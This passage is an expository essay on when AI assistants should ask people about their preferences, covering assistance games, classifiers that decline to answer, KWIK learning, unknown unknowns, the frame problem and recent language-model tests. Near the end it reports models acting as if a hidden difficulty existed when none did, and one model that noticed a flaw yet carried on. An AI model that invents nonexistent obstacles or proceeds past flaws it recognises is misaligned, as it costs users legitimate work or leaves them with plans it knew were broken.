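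Rohin Shah, who defended asking in the 2021 debate with Armstrong, had worked on these games with several colleagues. Their 2020 paper, *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, describes an agent that is uncertain about its goal and asks only when the answer could affect what it does next. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues explain in *AssistanceZero* (2025) that Shah's group also showed that if the human's way of behaving is fixed, the assistant faces an ordinary problem of acting under uncertainty, in which the goal is one more fact it can't observe directly. The assistant then needs no special rule about when to ask, because a question is just another action that has a downside and may improve later choices.

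This is close to a formal version of the good personal assistant Shah described in the debate. But it doesn't show that an agent can ask well without broad value knowledge, because the designers supply that knowledge at the start when they choose the possible goals and their probabilities. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. If the possible goals don't include "she wants to keep the letters", the assistant will behave like the one that gave no weight to her caring.

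Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger game, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, in which an assistant helps a player build a house in the video game Minecraft. The assistant cannot ask questions in words, but it learns from what the player does. For example, when it built a set of walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

However, all of these goals are arrangements of ten types of block on a small grid, and the researchers took them from a collection of houses. The set of goals is enormous, but it covers only one kind of thing that people care about. The assistant could work out exactly which house the player wanted and still have no way to represent her wish to build the roof herself. Later theory also uses a fixed set. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), for example, assumes a finite number of possible preferences.

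Even when the right goal is on the list, an agent that learns only by watching may give it too little weight. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show this with their block-building robot. After the first two blocks are stacked, the person's next move may fit both possible shapes. If the robot interprets that move as if the person were working alone, and starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, nothing the person does next can stop it from completing the wrong structure.

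They solve this by having the robot treat the move as a deliberate hint from someone who knows the robot is watching. If the robot could ask which shape the person wanted, a clear answer would also settle the matter. Asking can therefore lead an agent to the right goal even when it thinks that goal is unlikely, provided it has considered the goal at all.

Designers often give an agent the stakes along with its goals. In one test by Dong and colleagues, the agent had to identify an animal from a set of 100 or a disease from a set of 15. The researchers made the reward for a correct diagnosis ten times the reward for identifying the animal, so the agent never had to work out that the diagnosis mattered more. An assistant that finds a box of letters has nobody to tell it how much they matter.

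### Goals that come up in conversation

*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-universe assistance game, which replaces the single fixed goal with a set of goals that can grow, shrink and change during a conversation. A user might start by asking for cake ingredients, then decide on a vanilla cake for twelve, and mention only after a question that it mustn't contain dairy. The designers don't have to anticipate these goals, but something still has to come up with possible goals during the conversation.

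Ma and colleagues use a language model to propose new goals after each round of conversation, including ones the user hasn't stated, and to remove those that no longer seem likely. The model then compares the remaining sets of goals in pairs to estimate which are more plausible. The agent acts on the most likely goals and can keep discussing the doubtful ones with the user.

They also tested the ranking step separately on 30 multiple-choice questions. The pairwise method picked the right answer every time when the candidate list always included it, but when a language model generated the candidates, the method was right only about 33% of the time, roughly the same as a model that answered the questions directly.

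Coming up with the right possibility therefore seems to have been much harder than recognizing it. That would weaken the argument that an agent can simply ask, since an agent can't calculate the value of asking about a possibility it hasn't thought of. But the test was small, and its questions had definite correct answers. Asking about a person's preferences is different, because an agent can raise a general concern ("is there anything in here you'd want to keep?") without identifying the exact possibility.

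The robot in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) also works without a fixed list of goals. It asks when the information it expects to gain outweighs the burden of interrupting the person. But more information doesn't necessarily lead to a better outcome, as the breakfast picture illustrates.

REVOIR combines an open-ended set of goals with the value-of-information rule. In the test on ambiguous questions, a language model proposed five things the user might mean and scored how well each fitted the conversation. It then simulated the user's replies to several possible questions and estimated how much each question would improve its final answer. The calculation leaves out anything the user might want that isn't on the model's list, although the model can revise the list after every reply.

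Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tried REVOIR on simulated cooking tasks, where each user had hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk or having drinks served first. With no examples of what people might want, the assistant satisfied 49.5% of the preferences of users it hadn't seen before, about the same as an agent that always asked, while asking one-eleventh as many questions. When the researchers showed it the preferences of *other* users, the figure rose to 56%, about six points better than always asking.

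The examples showed the assistant the kinds of things people want in a kitchen, though not what a particular new user wanted. Better questions and better guesses probably both contributed, but the comparison doesn't separate their effects. It does suggest that some general knowledge of people can help an agent more than a great many extra questions. Even with the examples and almost no penalty for asking questions, the assistant failed to satisfy 44% of the new users' preferences, though it may have known about some of these and failed to act on them.

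## Is noticing that a choice may matter easier than knowing which option is right?

Suppose 60 out of every 100 parents would be happy for an assistant to post a holiday photograph with their children in it, and the other 40 would be upset. An assistant that knew these figures still couldn't tell what a particular mother wants, and studying another million parents wouldn't help. But the figures give it good reason to ask her.

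Detecting the problem is arguably easier than resolving it. To detect it, the assistant only needs to recognize a realistic possibility that she minds, which it can infer from facts about people in general. Broad categories such as privacy, heirlooms and other people's property will often be enough, as they were for the box of letters in the storage room. To resolve the problem, the assistant needs to know her exact priorities, such as whether she minds her own parents seeing the picture, or would make an exception for a cousin who wants it online.

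Machine-learning researchers have built several kinds of system that partly separate noticing that a choice may matter from knowing which option is right. These systems differ in what triggers a question and in how much their designers must supply beforehand.

### Classifiers that can decline to answer

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. An ordinary one always picks a category, however doubtful the case, but a classifier with a reject option can decline and leave the case to a person. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the best rule for declining. As Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, describe it, the classifier should decline when the expected loss from its best answer exceeds the cost of declining. If every error has a cost of 1, *Regression with Cost-based Rejection*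 (2023) gives the rule as:

> Decline if the probability of the likeliest answer ≤ 1 − c

Here c is how bad declining is relative to making an error. If an error is 100 times as bad as a question, c is 0.01, and the classifier should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is 1% or more. If an error is only ten times as bad, the classifier should ask when that chance is 10% or more.

Franc and his co-authors also show that the part of the system that decides when to decline doesn't need these probabilities. It needs only a score that ranks cases from least to most risky, and a cut-off. A detector could therefore rank photographs by how sensitive they are without containing any answer about whether to post them. But the paper's algorithms learn such a score from examples labelled with the right answers, which show where the classifier went wrong.

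The designers must also set the penalty for declining. Franc and colleagues note that this is difficult when errors and refusals are measured in different physical units. A mother's irritation at being asked is also hard to compare with her distress at seeing the photograph online. The designers can instead limit the average loss on the cases the classifier answers, or fix the share of cases it must answer. Both approaches lead to the same kind of rule, but someone still has to choose the limit or the share.

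Chow's rule also assumes that the probabilities are accurate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule no longer gives the best tradeoff when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes different cut-offs for different categories.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for a classifier to decline to answer. One is ambiguity, where the classifier can't recover the right answer from the input. More training data may not fix this, because the input may lack the fact that decides the answer. In the photograph case, that fact is what the mother wants, and she can supply it. The other reason is novelty, where a case is too unlike the training data.

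The survey also describes a design that completely separates detection from resolution, in which a filter inspects each case first and passes on only those it accepts. Designers typically use such a filter only to detect novel cases, because it only compares each case with the training data. To notice ambiguity, the detector needs some information from the part of the system that picks the answers. So detection may take less knowledge than resolution, but it usually draws on the same knowledge.

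### Learners that know what they know

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) sets a stricter standard, known as KWIK after the title. For each input, the learner must either give an accurate answer or output "I don't know", after which it observes the answer. A single wrong answer fails the whole run, and the number of times the learner can output "I don't know" must be limited.

The simplest KWIK learner starts with a list of hypotheses. It answers when all the remaining hypotheses agree and asks when they don't. Each reply rules out at least one hypothesis, so a learner that starts with N asks at most N − 1 questions.

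Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where one patron starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a certain peacemaker is there too. The owner wants to predict fights but doesn't know who either of them is. With 20 patrons, there are more than a million possible groups but only 380 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so 379 questions are always enough. The owner can also predict some evenings before asking anything. If all 20 patrons turn up, the peacemaker must be among them, so there will be no fight, whichever pair is the right one.

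A learner that keeps only its best guess can fail to see that it should ask. In another example from the same paper, an agent repeatedly chooses between three routes whose costs it doesn't know. After one trip along the middle route, it adopts a guess that fits everything it has seen. Under that guess, the middle route has the lowest cost, 13. The top route's actual cost is 12, but the agent keeps taking the middle route, which never produces evidence against the guess. A KWIK learner would recognize that its observations don't determine the cost of one stretch of the top route, and would try that route.

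A learner that must never be wrong can need a great many questions. Suppose a learner must find a rule that combines several conditions, such as "she minds if the object is old and handwritten and came from a relative". With 40 possible conditions, a learner that is allowed to guess makes at most 41 mistakes, while a KWIK learner, which can't guess, may need on the order of a million questions. Inconsistent answers add to the number. If someone's replies to one yes-or-no question varied like coin tosses, the bound in the paper would require 185 replies to estimate how often they say yes to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence.

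Here the designers have to supply the whole list of hypotheses, and the learner's answers are guaranteed to be accurate only if the list includes the true hypothesis.

### Noticing what the examples leave open

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, uses the term "inductive ambiguity identification" for the general problem of getting a learning system to notice when its training examples don't settle a new case, and to ask only then. The paper illustrates this with an old parable in which the US army built a neural network to tell American tanks from Soviet ones. The network did so well that the researchers became suspicious. They found that the Soviet tanks had all been photographed in sunshine and the American ones under cloud, so the network had learned to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

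A better system would notice that it had never seen a Soviet tank on a cloudy day, and would ask. A KWIK learner could do this if its list of hypotheses included both "the user cares about the type of tank" and "the user cares about brightness". The two hypotheses give different labels to a bright picture of an American tank, so the learner would ask about it. An active learner, which chooses the examples people label, might look for such a picture. A Bayesian classifier, which assigns probabilities to different settings of its variables, would be unsure about the picture if one variable represented how much brightness matters. Taylor and colleagues say that having the right variables is "quite difficult in practice".

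Another approach is to train several versions of a system and measure how much they disagree. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) describes a robot that learns by imitating a human supervisor. The robot compares the actions that several learned policies propose and treats a wide spread as a sign that the situation is new. Designers don't have to write out the hypotheses by hand, but the policies all learn from the supervisor's demonstrations, so they may share gaps.

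### Errors that raise no flag

If all of a learner's hypotheses are wrong in the same way, they agree, and the learner answers without asking. It then never receives the correction that would expose the mistake. Taylor and colleagues mention an extension of KWIK for cases where none of the hypotheses is correct, but the number of questions it needs can grow exponentially even for simple linear hypotheses.

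*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a classifier trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour separates the two groups perfectly, so the classifier may rely on colour alone. If it does, it will label a white dog as a cat with high confidence. A system that asks for help only when its confidence is low would not ask about the white dog. Similarly, an assistant that had only cleared offices, where old paper was always rubbish, could throw away somebody's old letters without asking.

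To find such errors, Lakkaraju and colleagues have a person check a limited number of the classifier's confident answers. Their method groups similar cases and directs more of the checks to groups where earlier checks found errors. This works if the errors cluster and the available features can identify the clusters, as whiteness and nose shape might identify the white dogs. Otherwise, they say, no algorithm would do better than blind search.

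In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost paid workers to find web pages that would fool classifiers for hate speech and adult content. Workers earned up to 50 cents a page, and the most for pages that exposed the classifier's most confident mistakes. The hate-speech classifier got 27% of the submitted pages wrong, compared with 9% of pages in the usual kind of test sample. For adult content, the figures were 25% and 16%. In a quarter of the errors the workers found, the classifier had passed an offensive page as harmless with 100% confidence.

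These confident errors seemed to form coherent groups that the classifiers missed. People could find them because they knew about kinds of hate speech that the designers had overlooked, including hatred of dwarves. Attenberg and colleagues assume that nobody would dispute the right label for a page once they saw it. If so, noticing the errors was hard and knowing the right label was easy, the reverse of the holiday photograph case. Armstrong's trapped cat was a similar case.

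### Allowing for what the agent hasn't thought of

The philosophers Steele and Stefánsson study the same difficulty in decision-making in *Beyond Uncertainty*. They define an agent as aware of a possibility if it could take the possibility into account without more evidence or reflection. They imagine a conservationist deciding whether to release a moth to control prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She considers whether the moth will eat the cactus, but it doesn't occur to her that it might eat native plants instead. If she doesn't suspect that she has missed something, she won't take her ignorance into account when she deliberates.

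She could do better if she suspected a gap. Steele and Stefánsson represent this suspicion with a catch-all, an extra entry in the list of possibilities for whatever she hasn't thought of. They apply it to a policy-maker deciding whether to cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The policy-maker may prefer to go ahead in every outcome she can describe, but still hold back because there may be others she hasn't thought of.

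Karni and Vierø (2014) work out a similar idea mathematically in *Awareness of Unawareness*. They consider a choice between an established medicine and a new one, each of which may succeed or fail, giving four combinations of outcomes. Adding a third outcome for each medicine, "none of the above", raises the number to nine. The agent gives this unknown outcome a probability and a value, which is low if the agent fears the unknown and high if it finds the unknown exciting.

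A catch-all for possibilities the agent hasn't thought of can give it reason to be careful, or to ask an open question such as "Is there anything about this medicine that worries you?", without knowing what the danger is. But the agent needs some basis for deciding how good or bad those possibilities are. *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (2025), a study of learners that discover new situations as they explore, assumes that undiscovered situations are very probably worth no more than the average known one. And an agent that attached the same worrying catch-all to every choice would have reason to ask about all of them.

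### New situations and important ones

Steele and Stefánsson suggest that people should be more open to overlooked possibilities when a situation is new or unusually complex, and that they can learn from past surprises which situations those are. An agent could use the same cues, but many new situations are trivial. An office assistant may never have seen a green stapler before, but nobody will mind which drawer it goes in. A familiar task can also matter. The assistant may have deleted thousands of old files, and the next one may be the only copy of somebody's thesis.

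Measuring novelty is itself hard. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that many novelty detectors actually test whether an input produces unusual internal features or a low-confidence prediction. These detectors miss new inputs that produce neither, and the paper shows that such methods cannot avoid some of these errors.

*ThriftyDAgger* addresses part of the problem by estimating both how novel the situation is and how likely the task is to fail, so the robot can also call for help when a situation is familiar but risky. Task failure is only one reason a choice may matter, though, since a robot could complete its task and break something else on the way.

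*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) describes an exploring robot that learns to alert its human supervisor more often when it predicts that their help would be useful. In simulation this policy did better than fixed thresholds, and in a study with a physical robot it improved exploration and reduced the supervisors' workload. People still trusted threshold-based alerts slightly more, probably because these came when the robot was visibly in trouble, for example when it had stopped. Predicting when help is useful comes closer to detecting importance than detecting novelty does, but exploration has a fairly clear measure of success. An assistant sorting through someone's belongings has no such measure until it knows something about what people value.

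### A thousand choices

Even with a good detector, an agent will ask many pointless questions when few choices matter. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 choices, of which 10 matter to its principal. If its detector misses 5% of those 10 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990, the agent will ask 59 questions on average, and about 50 of them will be pointless.

Attenberg and colleagues make a similar calculation for hate speech, which appears on fewer than one web page in 1,000. If a classifier correctly labels 95% of hateful pages and 95% of harmless ones, someone checking pages at random would have to read about 20,000 to find one hateful page it had missed, and would also find about 1,000 harmless pages it had wrongly flagged.

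The designers can change the balance by adjusting the threshold for how suspicious a choice must look before the agent asks about it. The figures below for the high and low thresholds are invented, but any detector that makes errors has this kind of tradeoff.

| Threshold | Important choices caught | Other choices flagged | Questions | Important choices missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 1% | 18 | 2 |
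| Medium | 95% | 5% | 59 | 0.5 |
| Low | 99% | 20% | 208 | 0.1 |
| None (ask about everything) | 100% | 100% | 1,000 | 0 |

Lowering the threshold from medium to low prevents four misses in every 10,000 choices but adds about 1,490 questions. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how bad a miss is compared with a question. If a miss is less than about 27 times as bad, the high threshold is better than the medium one. The medium threshold is best between about 27 and 370 times, and the low threshold is best between about 370 and 7,900 times. Above that, the agent should ask about every choice.

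These ranges are wide, so the designers only need a rough idea of the damage. If they thought a miss was 100 times as bad as a question, they could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction and still choose the right threshold. But the damage varies by far more than that from one miss to another. Throwing out a spare phone charger and throwing out the only photograph of somebody's dead father would each count as one miss. The agent needs a lower threshold for heirlooms than for chargers, and it can't set those thresholds without knowing roughly how much people care about each.

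### When the advantage disappears

Noticing that a choice may matter mostly saves the agent from having to know the individual. The agent still needs the same broad knowledge of people that the assistant in the storage room needs. Noticing is therefore most clearly easier than knowing which option is right when many people share a concern but settle it differently, as with the children's photograph.

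The advantage shrinks when a concern is peculiar to one person, because an agent needs the same private fact to notice the problem as to solve it. Suppose a woman can't bear to receive deliveries on the anniversary of her son's death. General knowledge of people wouldn't lead an agent to ask about that date. If the agent learned why the date mattered, it could deliver on another day with little need to ask.

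An agent can also know what people value and still not foresee that its plan will affect those things. For example, an agent that knows people care about their health may order a cheaper glue for a nursery floor without realizing that the glue gives off harmful fumes. It would have no reason to ask the parents, even though they could have told it at once that they didn't want the fumes. Knowing more about human values wouldn't help, because the agent is missing a fact about glue.

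## How can an agent find the few consequences that matter among all the others?

An agent may know that the nursery glue gives off fumes and still use it, because the fact never came up while it was planning. It knows too many other things about glue, floors and children to go through them all before every decision. The frame problem is how to work out which facts an action changes, and which facts bear on a decision, without examining all of them. AI researchers first encountered it as a technical difficulty in logic, and philosophers broadened it into a puzzle about how anyone notices what is relevant. It limits what an agent can learn by asking people, because the agent can't ask about a consequence it hasn't found.

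### The problem in logic

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem in 1969, while trying to get programs to plan by logical deduction. In one of their examples, a person looks up someone's number in the telephone book and then dials it. McCarthy and Hayes wrote rules for what looking up and dialling achieve, but couldn't prove from these that the call would go through, because the rules didn't exclude the possibility that the telephone had disappeared while the person was reading. They had to add a rule that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number.

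The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives a simpler example. One rule describes how painting an object changes its colour, and another how moving it changes its position. Someone paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. The rules imply that the object is now in the garden, but not that it is still blue, because they don't rule out that moving an object changes its colour. The designers have to add that moving an object doesn't change its colour and that painting it doesn't change its position. With 10 kinds of action and 20 kinds of fact, they may need up to 200 such statements, nearly all too obvious for anyone to mention.

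People seem to rely on one general assumption instead, that an action leaves something unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. Ordinary logic can't express this directly, because adding information never removes a conclusion. Researchers therefore developed logics that allow for exceptions. In 1991, Raymond Reiter published a compact alternative that needs only one rule, a successor-state axiom, for each kind of fact. For colour, the rule would be:

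> An object is blue after an action if and only if the action turned it blue, or it was blue before and the action didn't turn it another colour.

Twenty of these rules can replace the 200 statements. Murray Shanahan's 1997 book *Solving the Frame Problem* presents another solution in detail, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical problem as "more-or-less solved".

The designers still have to list everything that can change each fact. If somebody moves the object into a pot of red paint, Reiter's rule will give the right answer only if the designers listed that as a way to change the object's color.

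### Three robots and a bomb

In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), the philosopher Daniel Dennett introduced the wider problem with a story about three robots. The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. R1 knew the bomb was on the wagon too, but didn't realize that pulling out the wagon would bring the bomb along.

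Its designers build a second robot, R1D1, which works out the side effects of its plans before acting. It proves that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The bomb goes off as it starts to prove that the wheels will turn more times than there are wheels on the wagon. The third robot, R2D1, can tell relevant side effects from irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room doing nothing, and when the designers shout at it, it answers that it is busy ignoring thousands of irrelevant implications. It has to find each implication before adding it to the list of things to ignore, and the bomb goes off again.

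R2D1's mistake is to treat ignoring something as a task. Dennett cites Marvin Minsky's similar point that if designers add rules about relevance to a system that reasons by logic, the system still draws all the useless conclusions and also concludes that they are irrelevant. A useful planner has to leave most of what it knows unexamined.

More knowledge wouldn't have saved R1D1. Dennett supposes that it knows the exact probability of every effect of pulling the wagon: 0.7864 that the wheels will make a noise, 0.999996 that there will be no live elephants in the room, 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon, and so on. R1D1 would still have to find the figure for the bomb among all the others in time to use it. Dennett writes that "a walking encyclopedia will walk over a cliff" unless it can find the right knowledge at the right moment.

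An agent could have accurate estimates of everything its principal might want and still act before it had considered the one possibility worth asking about.

Lormand (1998), in the encyclopedia entry *Frame Problem*, doubts that philosophers were right to borrow the name. He describes their versions as "merely superficially related" objections to computational models of the mind. He may be right about the history, but a robot in R1's position would still have to notice the bomb.

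### Why no simple rule picks out what is relevant

Many AI programs avoid R1D1's problem by updating only the facts that an action directly changes and leaving the rest alone. The researcher Drew McDermott called this the "sleeping dog" strategy. For example, a robot that takes a cup out of a cupboard updates the cup's position and the cupboard's contents. If the cup had a spoon in it, the robot will now be wrong about where the spoon is. R1 made the same kind of mistake with the bomb.

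The designers could add a rule that things inside or on top of a moving object move with it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that rules like this can never cover everything, because any belief may be relevant to any other. He compared planning to science, where evidence from one field can count for or against a theory in another, and nobody can say in advance which evidence will be relevant. For example, whether to run a noisy washing machine tonight may depend on a neighbour's exam tomorrow. A rule that limited the agent to considering clothes, water and electricity would leave out the exam, and a rule that also included neighbours would still leave out a burst water main at the other end of town.

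Relevance also depends on the task. When a robot takes a cup from a cupboard to make tea, it matters that the robot can now fill the cup. If the robot is cleaning the cupboard, it matters more that the shelf where the cup stood is now bare. The designers could write separate rules for each situation, but to recognize which situation it was in, the robot would already have to know which features were relevant. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and early critic of AI, thought this led to an endless regress.

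Fast search doesn't solve the problem either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a search engine needs only a fraction of a second to find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins. The puzzle is how a system would work out that it should search for those two things.

Fodor's argument makes it hard to believe that any fixed rule could guarantee that an agent finds every relevant fact, but an agent might still find most of them. People have no such guarantee and usually find the facts they need, probably because the facts that matter in everyday life are often the ones that mattered last time. An agent with unusual plans would have less experience to rely on.

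### Two filters between a plan and a question

Before an agent can ask about a side effect, it must find what its plan will change, which is a question of fact, and then pick out the changes that someone would mind, which is a question of value. R1 failed at the first step because it never worked out that the bomb would move. The machine next to Armstrong's trapped cat could fail at the second. It might predict exactly what six centimetres would do to the cat and not see that as worth mentioning.

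Asking doesn't remove either filter, because an agent must foresee a consequence and recognize that it might matter before it can ask about it. Errors at the two filters add up. If an agent foresees 90% of the harmful consequences of its plans and recognizes 90% of those as harmful, it can ask about only 81% of all the harmful consequences. Its principal's answers can't help directly with the other 19%, however good they are.

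An agent can, however, leave some of the filtering to its principal. If R1 had asked "Shall I pull the wagon out?", anyone who could see the bomb would have said no, and R1 wouldn't have needed to recognize the danger itself. This works when the plan is short and the person can easily see what it leads to. It works much less well for Armstrong's plan of emails and computer commands.

If an agent applied the filters in order, it would have to list everything the plan changes before looking for changes that someone would mind, and it would end up like R1D1. It isn't even clear what a complete list would contain. Fodor defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. When he switches the fridge off, he changes every particle in the universe from a fridgeon into a non-fridgeon. Nobody would list this as a consequence, but it is hard to state a general principle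 that excludes it. Perhaps we leave it out because nobody cares about fridgeons. If so, even the supposedly factual list depends partly on values, much as Armstrong argued about which effects count as "large". A physicist could reply that fridgeons also play no part in explaining anything.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that living things never separate the two filters. Their senses evolved to pick out dangers and opportunities and ignore neutral background, so values act as "relevance filters" from the start, rather than being applied later to a neutral model of the surroundings.

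An agent could start from what people care about and work backwards. It would go through broad categories such as health, property, privacy and other people's feelings, and check whether its plan could affect each one. There are far fewer categories than consequences. If an agent laying a nursery floor checked whether anything in its plan could harm a child's lungs, it would be much more likely to think of fumes.

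If this is right, an agent needs knowledge of human values earlier than the debate about asking people what they want usually assumes. It needs that knowledge to decide which consequences to examine, as well as to judge the ones it finds. Broad knowledge is still enough for this.

Fodor's difficulty remains within each category, since almost anything could affect a child's health. Even a very simple value can require an open-ended search for facts. *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* describes a robot whose only ethical rule forbids knocking down a tower of soda cans that doesn't belong to its operator. The robot knows who owns which cans, so it has little trouble with the question of value. But in a crowded room, it would also have to notice when knocking down its operator's tower would bring down someone else's.

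### How people manage

People usually ask sensible questions without considering everything first. One explanation is that they satisfice, the economist Herbert Simon's term for stopping at the first option that is good enough. They use heuristics, or rules of thumb, to decide where to look, and they sometimes miss things they could have worked out. Fodor objected that this leaves the original question unanswered, because something still has to determine which facts the limited search covers. His objection matters to someone explaining how the mind works, but an engineer may be content with a search that usually looks in the right places, provided that what it misses is seldom disastrous.

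An agent can use stereotypes to decide where to look. Minsky and Roger Schank proposed giving machines a large stock of typical situations, each with a list of things to expect and watch for. If the list for clearing out a dead relative's house included letters and photographs, the agent might ask about them. Dennett doubts that stereotypes are enough, since systems that rely on them typically can't recover well when events don't fit. He also suggests that people avoid trouble less by planning well than by checking their progress often. Frequent checks help only if the agent catches a problem while it can still be fixed, which for R1 meant before the bomb went off and for the letters could mean while they were still in the bin.

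In Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's relevance theory, information is more relevant the more it changes what someone believes and the less effort it takes to process. They argue that human minds tend to pick out the most relevant information, partly because memory makes useful information easy to recall. In a 1996 reply to critics, they accepted that their theory doesn't solve the frame problem as Fodor defined it, but thought the critics were taking his definition too seriously.

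Their theory works especially well for conversation, where a speaker chooses words that make the important point easy to find. Nobody has arranged the side effects of a plan to be easy to find. The fumes from the glue, for example, might take a lot of effort to think of and still matter more than anything else about the floor.

Shanahan and the psychologist Bernard Baars suggested in 2005 that the brain divides the search among many specialist processes working in parallel. In their account, which builds on Baars's global workspace theory, each process looks for what is relevant to its own task, and the most important results reach a shared workspace where every other process can use them. An agent built like this might have one process watching for fire, another for breaches of privacy and another for wasted money, so no central part would need to examine everything. But somebody has to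 provide the right specialists, or a way for the agent to learn them. The agent also needs a way to decide which warning to attend to when several arrive at once, and this again depends on how much people care about each kind of harm.

Dreyfus thought the whole problem came from a false picture of the mind, in which skilled people start with neutral facts and select the relevant ones. In his view, a carpenter just sees that a joint needs tightening. Physics World's *why artifical intelligence has brought scientists and philosophers together* reports his claim that an AI inspired by the philosopher Martin Heidegger would show why the frame problem "doesn't occur". Familiar skills may well work as Dreyfus describes, but an agent most needs to ask when a situation is unfamiliar. Dreyfus thought that people's background familiarity with the world lets them step back in such situations and work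 out what is relevant, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he doesn't explain how.

The philosophers Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons applied the frame problem to morality in *What Does the Frame Problem Tell Us about Moral Normativity?* (2009). They argued that moral norms may not reduce to exceptionless general principles, and that people can master those norms anyway. If they are right, designers can't write the value filter as a list of rules, and the agent will have to learn it. The filter would then be harder to check, because nobody would have a complete list to compare it with.

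*What active inference still can't do (2025)* examines a recent attempt to solve the problem of relevance using active inference, a theory that treats perception and action as ways of reducing errors in the brain's predictions. It concludes that neither this theory nor any other framework in cognitive science has solved the problem yet. An engineer may still be able to build a system that finds relevant facts without having a theory of how it does so, but would then have to rely on tests to learn how often it fails.

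### Do language models escape the problem?

Language models don't plan by deducing consequences from a list of rules, so some people think the frame problem doesn't apply to them. Heylighen argues that they "side-step" it. If an answer has 500 words, each from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible answers, far too many for any computer to evaluate. A language model instead goes straight to continuations that are plausible in the context, based on patterns in what people have written. Because people's values shape what they write, the model absorbs values along with facts.

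*The frame problem in quantitative practice (2026)* argues instead that the frame "moved". Programmers no longer write the rules about what to consider, but their choice of training data, training objective and network design still limits what the model can take into account. In this view, larger models hide the problem without removing it. *The Metaphysics We Train (2026)* accepts that attention, the mechanism by which a model gives some earlier words more weight than others, seems to solve the mechanical problem Dreyfus identified, but objects that the model calculates relevance without caring about anything. That may not matter much for an AI that asks people what they want, as long as the calculation picks out the right consequences.

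The most optimistic test result comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (Oka, 2025). Oka told 13 models that they were guides in a city and gave them ten facts about it, including an old café, children playing in a square and an apartment building that could collapse at any moment. The models had to say which facts mattered for a route to the library, then revise the route when the path near the café closed. OpenAI's o3 did best, averaging 53.6 points out of 60. However, another language model, GPT-4o, graded the answers, and the prompt already contained all ten facts, few enough to check one by one. The test shows that a model can sort facts it is given, but not that it can find the relevant ones itself.

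Wu and Liu (2025), in *ProRAC*, tested whether models could keep track of what actions change in artificial worlds of crates, trucks and blocks. The models sometimes changed the state of objects that an action hadn't touched, or missed indirect effects. For example, a model might record that a block was now on the table but not that the block it had been sitting on was now uncovered. Wu and Liu got better results by having the model update the whole situation after each action. In one world, this raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on questions about effects from 52% to 100%. However, the models are older, the worlds are tiny, and the researchers supplied a description of what each action does. Updating the state of every object would be impractical in a real house.

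### The car wash

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash your car. Most language models recommended walking, even though the car has to be there. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality (2026)* calls this a clear example of the frame problem, because the question doesn't mention where the car is and the model has to infer that this matters. The example also shows a weakness in Heylighen's argument. Walking is a very plausible answer to most questions about going 50 metres, so a system that favours plausible continuations can go wrong when one unstated fact overrides the usual pattern.

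Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, varied the distance to see how models reached their answers. Six of seven models with downloadable weights recommended walking to a car wash 100 metres away, and switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The need to bring the car made driving somewhat more likely at every distance, but it should have ruled out walking.

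The researchers then tested ten models on 100 pairs of questions that differed by only a few words. In one pair, the object was either a couch, which is too heavy to carry, or a lamp. Claude Opus 4.6 always chose correctly when the hidden difficulty was present, but in 18% of trials without one, it acted as if there were. Across the ten models, the rate of this error ranged from 12% to 39%, compared with about 10% for human raters. The human rate is lower than it would otherwise be because the researchers kept only questions on which the raters largely agreed.

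An agent could look attentive just by asking about every conceivable problem. To test whether it has noticed what matters, researchers would need to remove the actual problem and see whether the agent stops asking about it.

Models often have the relevant knowledge but, like Dennett's walking encyclopedia, don't use it when it matters. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 requests with an unworkable plan, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and surrounded the flaw with distracting numbers. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8% of cases. Wu and colleagues chose the questions because they made models fail, so this isn't an estimate of how often models fail in ordinary use. When asked about the flaw separately, models that had gone along with the request could often explain what was wrong.

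One model, GLM-5.1, recognized the flaw but still went along with the request in 44% of cases. An agent like this could notice a problem with its plan and carry on without asking.

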